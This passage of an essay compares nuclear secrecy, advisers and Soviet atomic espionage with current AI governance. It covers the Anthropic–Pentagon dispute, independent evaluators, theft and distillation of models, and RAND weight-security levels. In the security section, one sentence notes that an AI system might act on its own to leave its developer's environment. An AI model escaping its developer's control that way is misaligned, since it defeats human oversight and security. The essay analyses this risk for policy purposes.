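Many physicists blamed Teller. Los Alamos National Laboratory says its scientists shunned him, and that summer Robert Christy, an old friend, refused to shake his hand. The government treated him much better, and he gained access to it as a member of the GAC from 1956 and director of Livermore from 1958.

Before the final decision, the council of the American Physical Society, whose president was Bethe, warned that advisers who feared punishment might give "politically safe" advice instead of sound advice. After the decision, several members of the GAC reported a serious morale problem in the AEC's laboratories. It is hard to know how many advisers held back, because people seldom record opinions they keep to themselves.

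The prominent scientists who had sided with Oppenheimer did not stay silent for long. In November 1957, after Sputnik, Eisenhower created the President's Science Advisory Committee out of an existing panel that Rabi had chaired, and both Rabi and Bethe served on the new committee. In 1958 Bethe led a study of whether the United States could detect Soviet nuclear tests. The study helped persuade Eisenhower to negotiate a test ban over the objections of Strauss and Teller. This advice was about as broad as the GAC's had been, and it came from people much closer to the president. Sputnik, rather than any regret about the hearing, had created the demand for it.

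The new committee still depended on the president's willingness to keep it. Richard Garwin, one of its members, led a critical review of a planned supersonic airliner and later testified in Congress against the project, which President Nixon supported. Nixon abolished the committee in 1973, partly because he resented such opposition. Because he could dissolve the committee, he could get rid of its advice without a hearing or any claim that Garwin was a security risk.

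### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's terms prohibited the Defense Department from using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require AI suppliers to allow any lawful use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what followed, drawing on a court opinion. Anthropic refused on 26 February, the day before Hegseth's deadline. On 3 March he formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

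Two courts have disagreed about this. In August a California judge, Rita Lin, found that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not yet decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree.

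Lin made much the same distinction as Rabi. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her ruling lets the department stop buying Claude, but not use the disagreement to label the company a security risk or tell military contractors to stop doing unrelated business with it. The appeals court's decision may already be affecting other suppliers. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors could become more careful about publicising disputes with the department, which is close to what Bethe's society feared in 1954.

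But Anthropic was a supplier negotiating a contract, whereas the AEC had asked Oppenheimer for his opinion. Anthropic's limits may be sincere, and they may also help it attract customers and staff. The department also has a legitimate worry, because an army that relies on a product needs to know that the supplier won't forbid a use during a war. That worry more easily justifies choosing another supplier than imposing the wider measures Lin blocked.

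Officials can therefore still turn a disagreement into a finding about security, as they did in 1954. This was so effective against Oppenheimer because the government controlled nearly all American nuclear secrets, which left him nowhere else to go. That condition is mostly missing for Anthropic, which could sue, sell to other customers and, in November, raise a record sum from investors. A small company that depended on defence contracts would be in a position much more like Oppenheimer's.

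### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including some Anthropic employees, so the company switched off both models for everyone. *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department had first reviewed its national security concerns.

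The order came during the Pentagon dispute, but the timing alone doesn't show that it was a punishment. A powerful model can raise real security concerns whatever its maker thinks about surveillance. This case is therefore a poor match for the hearing. Still, a company has reason to be careful about criticising officials who can shut down its best products overnight.

### Who now fills the adviser's place

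The members of the GAC knew the government's secrets, and most earned their living outside the government. With AI, the companies hold most of the secrets. The companies' researchers know the models best, but their salaries and shares depend on their employer's success. Government experts have no such financial stake, but they rely on the companies for much of what they know. Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities and check the developers' safety measures, come closest to filling the GAC's role.

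In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described OpenAI's agreements with METR and three other research organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The organisations work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

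These evaluators can speak to the public, which the GAC couldn't do in 1949. But the lesson of the hearing applies more directly to them than to Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, because they depend on the organisation they are judging for access. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, but those examiners have a legal right to be there, while METR is there because Anthropic agreed to let it in. An evaluator with the right to publish can release a harsh report, but may write a milder one if it expects to lose access afterwards. The arrangements are too new for anyone to know how the companies will react to a report that seriously damages them.

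Such agreements could adopt Smyth's standard, so that a company could end an evaluator's access for leaking confidential information but not for reaching an unwelcome conclusion. Someone outside the company would have to decide which had happened, to avoid the conflict of interest that arose in 1954, when Strauss helped bring the case against Oppenheimer and then voted on it.

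## What Soviet espionage gained

A spy can tell a foreign government that a bomb is possible, which methods of making one are worth trying, or exactly how to build it. The United States showed everyone that a bomb was possible when it destroyed Hiroshima, and within a week it had published a good deal about the methods. The spies' most distinctive contribution to the Soviet atomic bomb was therefore the detailed design. How much time that saved depends on whether Soviet physicists were held up by the lack of a design or the lack of plutonium.

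### Warnings that Moscow ignored

In July 1941 a British committee code-named MAUD reported that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb. The report lay unread in Washington until Oliphant asked about it. It reached Moscow that October through John Cairncross, a British spy for the Soviet Union, but the historian David Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that nobody there acted on it. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Beria thought the material from his British spies was suspiciously good. *Stalin & the Bomb*, a 1995 Carnegie Quarterly article about Holloway's book, quotes a Soviet intelligence officer as saying Beria feared that the enemy wanted to lure the Soviet Union into spending huge sums on work that had no future.

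Kurchatov, the physicist who was about to take charge of the Soviet project, first saw the report in late 1942. He wrote that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought. They could judge this for themselves, since in 1941 two of them, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, had calculated a critical mass of 10 kilograms, close to the British figure. Their calculation started from a paper that the physicist Rudolf Peierls had published openly in Cambridge.

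By the summer of 1945 the spies had told Moscow that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb on 10 July and expected a yield of 5 kilotons. The test took place six days later, and the explosion was about four times as powerful as expected. It is less clear whether Moscow knew how the Americans planned to use the bomb. Carnegie Quarterly writes that Fuchs had reported a plan to use it on Japan, but Holloway said in 2018 that he had seen no document showing that Soviet leaders knew. Stalin gave the Soviet project top priority only after Hiroshima. Until then he had funded little more than laboratory work, despite nearly four years of secret reports that a bomb could be built.

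### The spies and what they had access to

In *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (2019), Klehr and Haynes identified Oscar Seborer as the fourth known Soviet spy at wartime Los Alamos, after Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass. George Koval spied at other Manhattan Project sites.

| Spy | Position | What he had access to |
|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Senior theoretical physicist | The implosion design as a whole, and the plant that enriched uranium gas |
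| Theodore Hall | Junior physicist | Work on the plutonium bomb |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist | The shapes of the explosive charges and how the laboratory cast them |
| Oscar Seborer | Army technician | The circuit that fired all the detonators at the same moment |
| George Koval | Army technician who monitored radiation | Plants at Oak Ridge and at Dayton, Ohio, which made polonium for the device that starts the chain reaction |

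Fuchs did by far the most damage. Los Alamos told its technicians only what they needed to know for their jobs, but its scientists could attend meetings across the laboratory. Carr (2020), in *Oscar Seborer*, points out that Fuchs therefore knew something about the work of every major division. He was also one of the few people who thoroughly understood implosion. He told the Soviet Union that plutonium from a reactor contains nuclei that split on their own, so a gun-type bomb made with it would go off too early. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to measure, so they couldn't have found this out themselves. In September 1945 he reported how fast the Americans were producing uranium-235 and plutonium. The following month Beria received a detailed plan of the plutonium bomb, according to *The Soviet Program Takes Root*. Hall and Greenglass supplied further information about implosion, which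 Soviet physicists could compare with Fuchs's account.

It is much harder to say what Seborer and Koval contributed. Isidore Needleman, the lawyer who passed on Seborer's material, told a friend who was an FBI informant that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb". But Needleman was no physicist, and Carr found no evidence of what Seborer passed on. Carr rejects a claim in the *New York Times* that Seborer played a crucial part, and ranks his information with that of Greenglass, as useful but narrow. This seems right on the evidence so far, though the circuit was worth having, because a bomb whose detonators fire at slightly different times won't work. Russia made Koval a national hero in 2007, after his death, and Russian accounts credit him with help on the polonium device, but an award made sixty years later is weak evidence of what the designers used.

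### How Kurchatov used the material

Kurchatov wrote that espionage had given him "very important guidelines" and let him skip many laborious stages of research. In September 1944 he was working through a new batch of about 3,000 pages of intelligence. He couldn't tell most of his colleagues where his ideas came from, so he suggested promising lines of work at meetings and let them do the research. Many of them assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems, and Kurchatov gained a reputation for brilliant intuition.

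He also used the documents to check results. Soviet physicists later told a story in which he would compare a colleague's new formula with the papers in his safe, announce that it was wrong and send the man away to try again. He could check the documents too, because a matching Soviet calculation suggested that the stolen one wasn't a trick. To make these checks, Soviet physicists had to repeat much of the American work, which reduced the time that espionage could save.

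Beria didn't fully trust his own scientists either. In 1946 the Americans invited Soviet observers to watch nuclear tests in the Pacific. After the first Soviet test, in August 1949, Beria asked one of those observers, the physicist Mikhail Meshcheryakov, whether the explosion looked like the ones he had seen there.

*The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) describes the bomb Beria was asking about as a "Sovietized" copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov had copied it because they were under pressure to finish quickly. They could be confident that this design worked.

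### How much time the spies saved

The usual estimate is that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Wanganui Chronicle's *GREAT HELP GIVEN RUSSIA BY BRITISH SPY* (1950) reports that Gordon Dean, the AEC's chairman, gave this figure in an interview that November. Dean knew what Fuchs had seen, but he had to guess how long Soviet physicists would have taken without that information. Holloway, who later interviewed some of them, gives a slightly higher estimate. Carnegie Quarterly reports that the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, roughly one and a half to three years later than it did.

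Both estimates have to allow for what the United States itself published. On 12 August 1945 it released the Smyth report, its official account of the project, and a Russian translation soon followed. The report explained that reactors could make plutonium and that chemists could separate it from uranium, and it identified the methods the Americans had pursued to enrich uranium. Anyone starting a crash programme that month could have used it to choose between methods. Spies had told Kurchatov about plutonium two years earlier, but he had little money to act on it in that time.

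The Smyth report did not mention implosion. Without the spies, Soviet physicists would probably have planned a plutonium gun and not discovered that it wouldn't work until they had reactor-made plutonium to test. Los Alamos, with its exceptional staff, took about a year to get from that discovery to the Trinity test. A smaller Soviet team might have needed two. That delay is much the same as Dean's figure, provided that everything else needed for the bomb would have been ready before the design.

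The dates suggest that it wouldn't have been. Beria had a detailed plan by October 1945, and the copy exploded almost four years later. Kurchatov had originally aimed for 1947. Suppose the first plutonium would have been ready in mid-1949 regardless. If Soviet designers working alone would have finished a year after that, the stolen plan brought the test forward by one year, even if it spared them three years of design work. If they would have finished in 1948, it didn't bring the test forward.

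A shortage of uranium caused much of the delay. The Manhattan Project had ore from the Belgian Congo, but in August 1945 the Soviet Union didn't know where its uranium would come from, because it had hardly looked for any. That spring, Khariton and a colleague had found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a warehouse in Neustadt, Germany. Kurchatov thought this saved a year on the first experimental reactor, which started in December 1946. This lucky find may therefore have saved as much time as Fuchs did. American troops had reached a larger German store first and removed 1,000 tons. The United States had also openly sent the Soviet Union some uranium compounds under Lend-Lease, its wartime programme for supplying allies, but less than a ton.

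In 1946 Soviet prospectors found large uranium deposits in the Erzgebirge mountains, in the Soviet zone of Germany. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the Soviet project, and about half of them were mining uranium or searching for it.

The Soviet Union also had trouble turning ore into bomb material. Holloway says the first Soviet plutonium production reactor had to shut down for a year. Fuchs had worked out the theory of the control system for the American gas enrichment plant and suggested ways to make it more efficient, yet the Soviet Union produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

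All this makes the lower end of the range more likely if we count only the bomb's design. But the spies also sent thousands of pages about reactors and enrichment plants, which may have spared Soviet engineers some mistakes. Holloway, who knows the uranium story well, still favours 1951 or 1952.

Fuchs also gave the Soviets production figures. According to Carnegie Quarterly, these showed Stalin that the United States had only nine bombs in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and fifty-six in 1948. Fuchs left Los Alamos in June 1946, so the later numbers must have been projections or have come from someone else. Even so, Stalin seems to have known more about the American stockpile than Senator McMahon, who complained in 1949 that nobody would tell him its size. Knowing how few bombs the Americans had helps to explain why their monopoly didn't intimidate Stalin.

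### The Fuchs-von Neumann patent

Espionage contributed much less to the hydrogen bomb, although Fuchs did give the Soviet Union an early version of the idea that eventually made it work. On 28 May 1946 he and John von Neumann filed a secret patent application for a way to ignite the Super. Goncharov (1997), in *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction in the Soviet Union*, describes the invention, which worked roughly like this:

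1. A uranium gun bomb explodes and gives off intense radiation.
2. The radiation passes into a surrounding layer of beryllium oxide, and an opaque casing keeps it from escaping.
3. A small capsule of deuterium and tritium sits inside that layer. The radiation heats both materials to about the same temperature, but the beryllium oxide releases more electrons, so its pressure is higher and it squeezes the capsule.
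4. The capsule ignites and sets off a much larger quantity of deuterium.

Fuchs and von Neumann proposed radiation implosion five years before Teller and Ulam, but only to ignite the old Super, whose main charge of deuterium was not compressed and would not have kept burning. Teller and Ulam used radiation to compress the main charge, keeping the fuel cool because cool material is easier to compress.

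Fuchs handed over a description in London on 13 March 1948. In *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, De Geer (2018) reports hearing the former intelligence officer Vladimir Barkovsky say at a 1996 conference that he had collected the papers. According to another Russian account, Barkovsky's colleague Alexander Feklisov collected them.

Bethe and Teller argued in 1952 about how much Fuchs's information had helped the Soviet Union. Bethe wrote that every important point of the 1946 programme had turned out to be wrong, so a Soviet project based on that information would have failed in the same way. He thought the United States could only be happy about that. Teller replied that the step from the 1946 ideas to the successful design was fairly small, and that Fuchs had attended the conference where people discussed radiation implosion.

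Soviet documents released since then mostly support Bethe. Khariton read Fuchs's papers in the spring of 1948 and noted that the remarks about a transparent layer and an opaque shell were "so far not quite clear". Beria's officials let very few people see the papers. In Zeldovich's group, which was studying the Super, only Zeldovich had access. In January 1954 he and Sakharov proposed using an atomic bomb to compress a second device, but they still expected a shock wave to compress it. They realized only that March or April that radiation could do so, six years after Fuchs had delivered his papers. Zeldovich may have half remembered them. Wellerstein and Geist conclude that the spies' information on fusion was of limited value and led to neither of the two Soviet designs.

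The papers' one large effect was to alarm the leadership into setting up Tamm's group. A version of the layered bomb that Sakharov devised there later became the second stage of the full-scale weapon. So Fuchs's warning that the Americans were studying a hydrogen bomb mattered more than his description of one. Even the warning was partly public, since in October 1945 *The Times* of London reported a speech in which Oliphant said that a bomb a hundred times more powerful than those used on Japan was now possible. Beria sent a physicist to Copenhagen to ask Niels Bohr about it, and Bohr said he didn't believe in such a weapon.

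The patent probably helped the Americans more than the Soviets. Goncharov writes that the igniter in the American George test of 1951 was based on it, and preparing for that test helped lead Teller to the successful design.

De Geer also repeats a story about a leak in the other direction. Arnold Kramish, who had been the AEC's liaison with the CIA, believed he had inspired Ulam by showing him a report on Soviet experiments that used magnetic fields to compress fusion fuel. The story depends on Kramish's recollection alone. Hirsch and Mathews instead trace Ulam's idea to his own work on making fission bombs more efficient.

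### Did fallout give away the secret?

Hirsch and Mathews proposed in 1990 that the Soviet Union learned the secret of the hydrogen bomb from airborne debris of the Mike test of November 1952. In strongly compressed fuel, fusion releases neutrons so densely that a uranium nucleus can absorb many of them almost at once. This produces very heavy isotopes and even new elements, such as einsteinium and fermium, which were first discovered in Mike's debris. A skilled chemist who found such atoms in fallout could infer that the fuel had been compressed far more than ordinary explosives could manage. Bethe called this the key to the whole business, and he thought the work would have taken about three years, the time between Mike and the Soviet test of 1955.

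British scientists told Bethe in 1960 that they had learned this way, by studying debris that the Americans had collected from the 1955 Soviet test and shared with them.

But the evidence that Soviet physicists could have done the same doesn't show that they did. In 1953 they were unsure whether Mike was a fusion explosion, which suggests that they hadn't analysed its debris well. Zeldovich and Sakharov's memorandum of January 1954 is also hard to explain if they had learned the secret from Mike. By then they had the idea of compression, which fallout could have revealed, but they had reached it by trying to improve the layered bomb.

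Bravo is a better candidate, because Soviet aircraft collected its debris and the breakthrough came within weeks. Holloway, however, says that Soviet scientists used the debris to establish that the explosion was thermonuclear, not to work out the design. They also had a hint from a public speech on 17 February 1954, in which Sterling Cole, the chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, described Mike's enormous destructive power. Soviet designers already knew that the layered bomb had little room to grow, so they learned from news of much larger explosions that a better method existed. That news is a more likely explanation for the breakthrough than a chemical analysis, which nobody has found in the archives.

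### Why they did it

Most of the spies were communists before they had any secrets to pass on. Fuchs joined the German Communist Party, which he then saw as the main force resisting the Nazis, as a student in 1932 and fled to England the next year. Seborer's brothers and sister were all close to the American Communist Party. Greenglass was a communist, and his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, recruited him. Koval was a trained Soviet agent.

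Hall was 19 when he approached Soviet intelligence in 1944. He said in 1997 that he had feared what the United States might do with a monopoly on the bomb, especially if an economic depression followed the war. Sakharov similarly defended his own work, believing the world was safer with more than one nuclear power.

Hall's fear had some basis, since some American generals wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. But the government turned them down for reasons that had little to do with Soviet bombs. If the spies saved the Soviet program a year or more, then without them the American monopoly would have lasted past the start of the Korean War in June 1950. Its earlier end may have kept the United States from using atomic bombs in Korea, or it may have made Stalin more willing to approve the North Korean invasion. Hall couldn't have predicted either, and he made the decision for everyone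 else on the project. His decision is an extreme case of the unilateralist's curse, because any one of thousands of people could have ended the secrecy alone.

### The effect in the United States

Fuchs signed his confession on 27 January 1950, four days before Truman's announcement about the hydrogen bomb, but the confession apparently influenced only Truman's second order, on 10 March.

In between, Brigadier General Herbert Loper, who helped represent the armed forces in dealings with the AEC, estimated the most the Soviet Union could have achieved with Fuchs's help. He assumed that a large Soviet effort had begun in 1943, although German prisoners returning from the Soviet Union had given the CIA good evidence against this. He concluded that the Soviet stockpile might equal the American one and that a hydrogen bomb might already be in production. At the end of 1950, the Soviet Union actually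 had five atomic bombs and the United States had 298.

Teller later remarked on the irony that Fuchs, who gave away the atomic secrets, had also helped to bring about the American hydrogen bomb. Officials feared that Fuchs had given away a hydrogen bomb design, but within months American calculations showed that the design was hopeless.

### What secrecy could protect

Dean said in 1950 that thousands of people knew the size, shape and appearance of the bomb, and that this hardly mattered. He worried about the roughly 150 Americans who knew how to make one. Los Alamos divided up the work, which limited what a machinist or technician could steal. This could do little to limit what Fuchs could steal, because somebody had to understand how the parts fitted together and the laboratory needed his help with that.

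Secrecy also failed to protect information that could be written down, such as a critical mass, a list of promising methods or a drawing of the bomb. It better protected the practical skill of running a reactor or an enrichment plant, which Soviet engineers had to learn from their own breakdowns. When secrets leaked, Soviet secrecy sometimes kept them from the people who could have used them, as happened with the patent.

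The Americans delayed the Soviet bomb most effectively by controlling material. They shipped German uranium out of the Soviet zone, and Groves had a uranium metal plant near Berlin bombed before Soviet troops could capture it. But this worked only while ore was scarce. Groves believed the West could control nearly all the world's uranium, but he was wrong because few countries had ever had a reason to look for it.

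## Theft and copying of AI capability

Even with a stolen design, the Soviet Union took almost four years to build a plutonium bomb, partly because it lacked uranium. Someone who stole an AI model's weights would have a much shorter wait, because the weights are the finished product. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists only two other things a thief would need: the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which an expert might work out from the weights, and enough compute to run the model.

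Running a model costs far less than training one. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent for about 750 words.

Compute still limits what a thief can do with a stolen model. A few chips might be enough for a small team of hackers, but a government that wanted to run thousands of copies at once would need a large data centre. Several governments and many companies already have one, whereas in 1945 only the United States had plants that could make material for a bomb.

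### How capability spreads

| Route | What the receiver gets | What it still needs | Closest nuclear case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | A working model, free of the owner's monitoring | Compute to run it | Britain's purchase of American Polaris missiles |
| Stolen training methods | A better or cheaper way to train its own models | Compute, data and skilled engineers | Fuchs's plan of the plutonium bomb |
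| Stolen chip designs | Plans for hardware | A factory that can make the chips | Fuchs's work on the American enrichment plant |
| Distillation | Some of a stronger model's skills | A good model of its own, compute and access to the stronger model | British analysis of debris from the Soviet test of 1955 |
| Hired staff | Practical skill, including knowledge of what failed | Compute and colleagues | British scientists who went home from Los Alamos |
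| Published papers | Ideas, at the same time as everyone else | Compute, and someone who sees why they matter | The French fission papers of 1939 |
| Openly released weights | A working model | Compute to run it | None |

Nobody stole a finished atomic bomb, so the closest nuclear parallel to stealing an AI model's weights is Britain's purchase of Polaris missiles from the United States. Ord dates Britain's long-range nuclear missiles to this acquisition, in 1968. Britain got a working missile without learning to design the next one, and it later replaced Polaris with Trident, which was also American. Someone who stole a model's weights would also be unable to build a replacement, but unlike Britain would have no friendly supplier to provide one.

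Stolen methods are less useful at first than stolen models, but they can stay useful for longer. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which improves a model by having people rate its answers. Someone who stole the technique before it was published would have gained no model, but could have improved every model they trained afterwards.

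Methods are also harder to guard than weights. A set of weights is a very large file, while experts at a RAND workshop said some of the most important ideas in AI could leak through an overheard phone call. Staff who change jobs take such ideas with them. Congress cut off most nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, but British scientists had already gone home from Los Alamos with what they knew. Britain still took until 1952 to test a bomb, because it had to build its own plants.

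Published research helps a rival only if the rival notices it. The Soviet Union missed the 1940 American paper on neptunium for three years, until its spies drew attention to plutonium. Someone who obtains an AI model's weights can use them without any such insight. RAND points out that once a developer has released the weights, there is no value in guarding particular copies. A leak can have the same effect, as happened to Meta in 2023 when one of its language models appeared online.

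### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented theft of AI secrets involved chips and data centres. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files described Google's AI chips and the software that lets thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. While still at Google, he founded a company in China, Zhisuan, that proposed to train large models.

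In January 2026 a jury convicted former Google engineer Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage charges required proof that he knew or intended his conduct would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions in August. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". The judge also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

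A court sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. He is appealing. In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

To build a supercomputer from the files, Zhisuan would still have needed a manufacturer for the chips, just as the Soviet Union still needed working enrichment plants after Fuchs had supplied some of the theory.

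The case is weak evidence of spying by the Chinese state, and the ruling removed most of that evidence. But court cases are a poor guide to how much states steal, because they leave out the thieves who are never caught. Oscar Seborer, for example, spied at Los Alamos, but historians publicly identified him only in 2019. The case is better evidence about security. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that Google detected the theft and reported it, but by then a disorganised employee had been copying files for a year, and a trained agent would presumably have done better.

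### Distillation

A developer distils a model by sending it many questions, keeping the useful answers and training another model on them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer said this lets a team with little compute pay for an expensive answer once and reuse it.

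The student model learns only selected skills from the stronger model, and its developer still needs compute. Similarly, the British scientists who studied Soviet fallout still had to design their own bomb.

In September 2026 the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), alleges that the companies extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that they used intermediaries to get around American developers' location restrictions. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but call it the core of these companies'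 strategy.

The advisory's list of the models that DeepSeek distilled can't be right as printed. It says DeepSeek had used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, by mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, while OpenAI released GPT-5 that August and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek may have used some of the other models on the list for later versions of R1 and V3.

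The agencies also don't estimate how much of any Chinese model's ability came from distillation. The token count doesn't settle this either. Billions of tokens are a tiny fraction of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek reported using for V3's main training, but a few thousand good examples can teach a useful skill to a model that already has broad knowledge.

When American officials raised distillation in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one of several factors, including better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

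The second view fits the public evidence better. Distillation isn't illegal, though it can break a developer's terms of use. It helps explain how a follower stays close to the leader, but a company that only distilled would always depend on someone else to build the stronger model. The Shanghai researchers also warned that relying on it too heavily could stifle original work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's success with relatively little compute to several innovations in its methods, including distillation.

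Even limited copying can matter for security. A Reuters review, reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that Chinese military researchers had trained systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models. A developer can prevent this kind of copying, called distillation, by keeping a model to itself, but then it can't sell the model.

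### How much of a lead a theft removes

A rough calculation shows how long stolen weights stay useful. It measures progress in effective compute, which counts both the computing power used in training and improvements in how well developers use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the compute in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year, while better methods have added roughly another threefold. Together they give a fifteenfold increase each year. The example also assumes the following:

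- The leader is six months ahead of its rival.
- The rival steals the leader's newest weights on the day training finishes, and has enough chips to run the model.
- The leader continues at the same pace, and the rival doesn't steal anything else.

At fifteenfold a year, six months of progress is a factor of √15, or about 3.9. The theft removes the whole six-month lead on the first day. Two months later, the stolen model is two months behind the leader's best but still four months ahead of anything the rival could have made itself. After six months, the rival's own programme has produced an equally good model, so the stolen one no longer gives it any advantage.

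The result changes with the rival:

| Rival | Lead before the theft | When its own models match the stolen one | Lead at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progresses as fast as the leader | 6 months | After 6 months | 6 months |
| Increases its compute only 2.5-fold a year | 6 months | After 8 months | 8 months and growing |
| Progresses as fast, but starts far behind | 24 months | After 24 months | 24 months |
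| Progresses as fast, and learns enough from the weights to halve the compute its models need | 6 months | After 3 months | 3 months, permanently |

The weights are therefore worth most to a thief who is far behind, and they lose value over time if the thief can only run them. Knowledge gained from the weights stays useful for longer. At these rates, halving the compute needed is worth about three months, and the thief keeps that gain until the leader finds the same saving.

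Two things could make a theft more serious than it appears from these figures. A few weeks may be long enough to do great harm, for instance with a model that is very good at breaking into computers. And if the stolen model can do AI research, the thief can use it to develop the next model faster, so the advantage gained from the theft might not fade at all.

### How well companies protect their weights

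RAND defines five security levels by the attackers that each would probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Most professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

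At SL3, a company gives few people access to the weights and requires them to use software that makes copying difficult. At SL4, it isolates the storage and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. The limit works because the files are large. If a model takes up two terabytes and data can leave at one megabyte a second, copying it takes 23 days, which gives the company time to notice.

Fuchs spied from inside the laboratory for a state that later made the bomb its top priority, so only SL5 is designed for someone like him. Unlike a bomb, an AI system may also act on its own to leave the environment where its developer runs it, so security has to cover the model as well as the people around it.

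Companies reveal little about which security level they meet. The August 2025 post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* reports that Google DeepMind said it had reached SL2. OpenAI described its security as sufficient without naming the attackers it could stop. Anthropic's standard excluded attacks by insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that handle weights. The post criticizes this exclusion because it probably covers many employees, and an outside hacker who took over one of their accounts would have the same access.

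A 2026 newsletter, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, gives its own estimate that the leading companies are at roughly SL3, which would still leave them vulnerable to states. One incident it describes suggests that even this may be too high. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Using a model is much less serious than taking its weights, but SL3 is supposed to cover a company's suppliers.

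### Ord's argument about secrecy

Ord argues that secrecy won't give the leading AI developer time to delay work on control until just before AI reaches general intelligence, as some people have suggested doing. Even with security as good as at Los Alamos, he expects key ideas to leak within roughly two months to two years of a breakthrough. Rivals would then be close behind, so research on safety and control has to go on alongside the work of making AI more powerful.

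Nuclear history supports his claim about leaks better than his claim about rivals. The Soviet Union needed years to build a bomb it already had the plans for. France first tested one in 1960 and China in 1964, long after the main ideas were public. An AI developer with stolen methods but few chips might likewise stay years behind.

Ord's conclusion still holds for the rivals that matter most today. Other American companies and the best Chinese ones already have skilled engineers and large data centres, so they could use a stolen method almost immediately. Ord wrote mainly about ideas, but stolen weights would remove a lead faster than any stolen idea could.

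Ord himself raises the objection that only the Soviet Union spied so successfully, and that it had the unusual advantage of many communist sympathisers abroad. He thinks this has some force, but suggests that a belief in open technology could motivate people to leak AI secrets today. Ding's case suggests that money could too.

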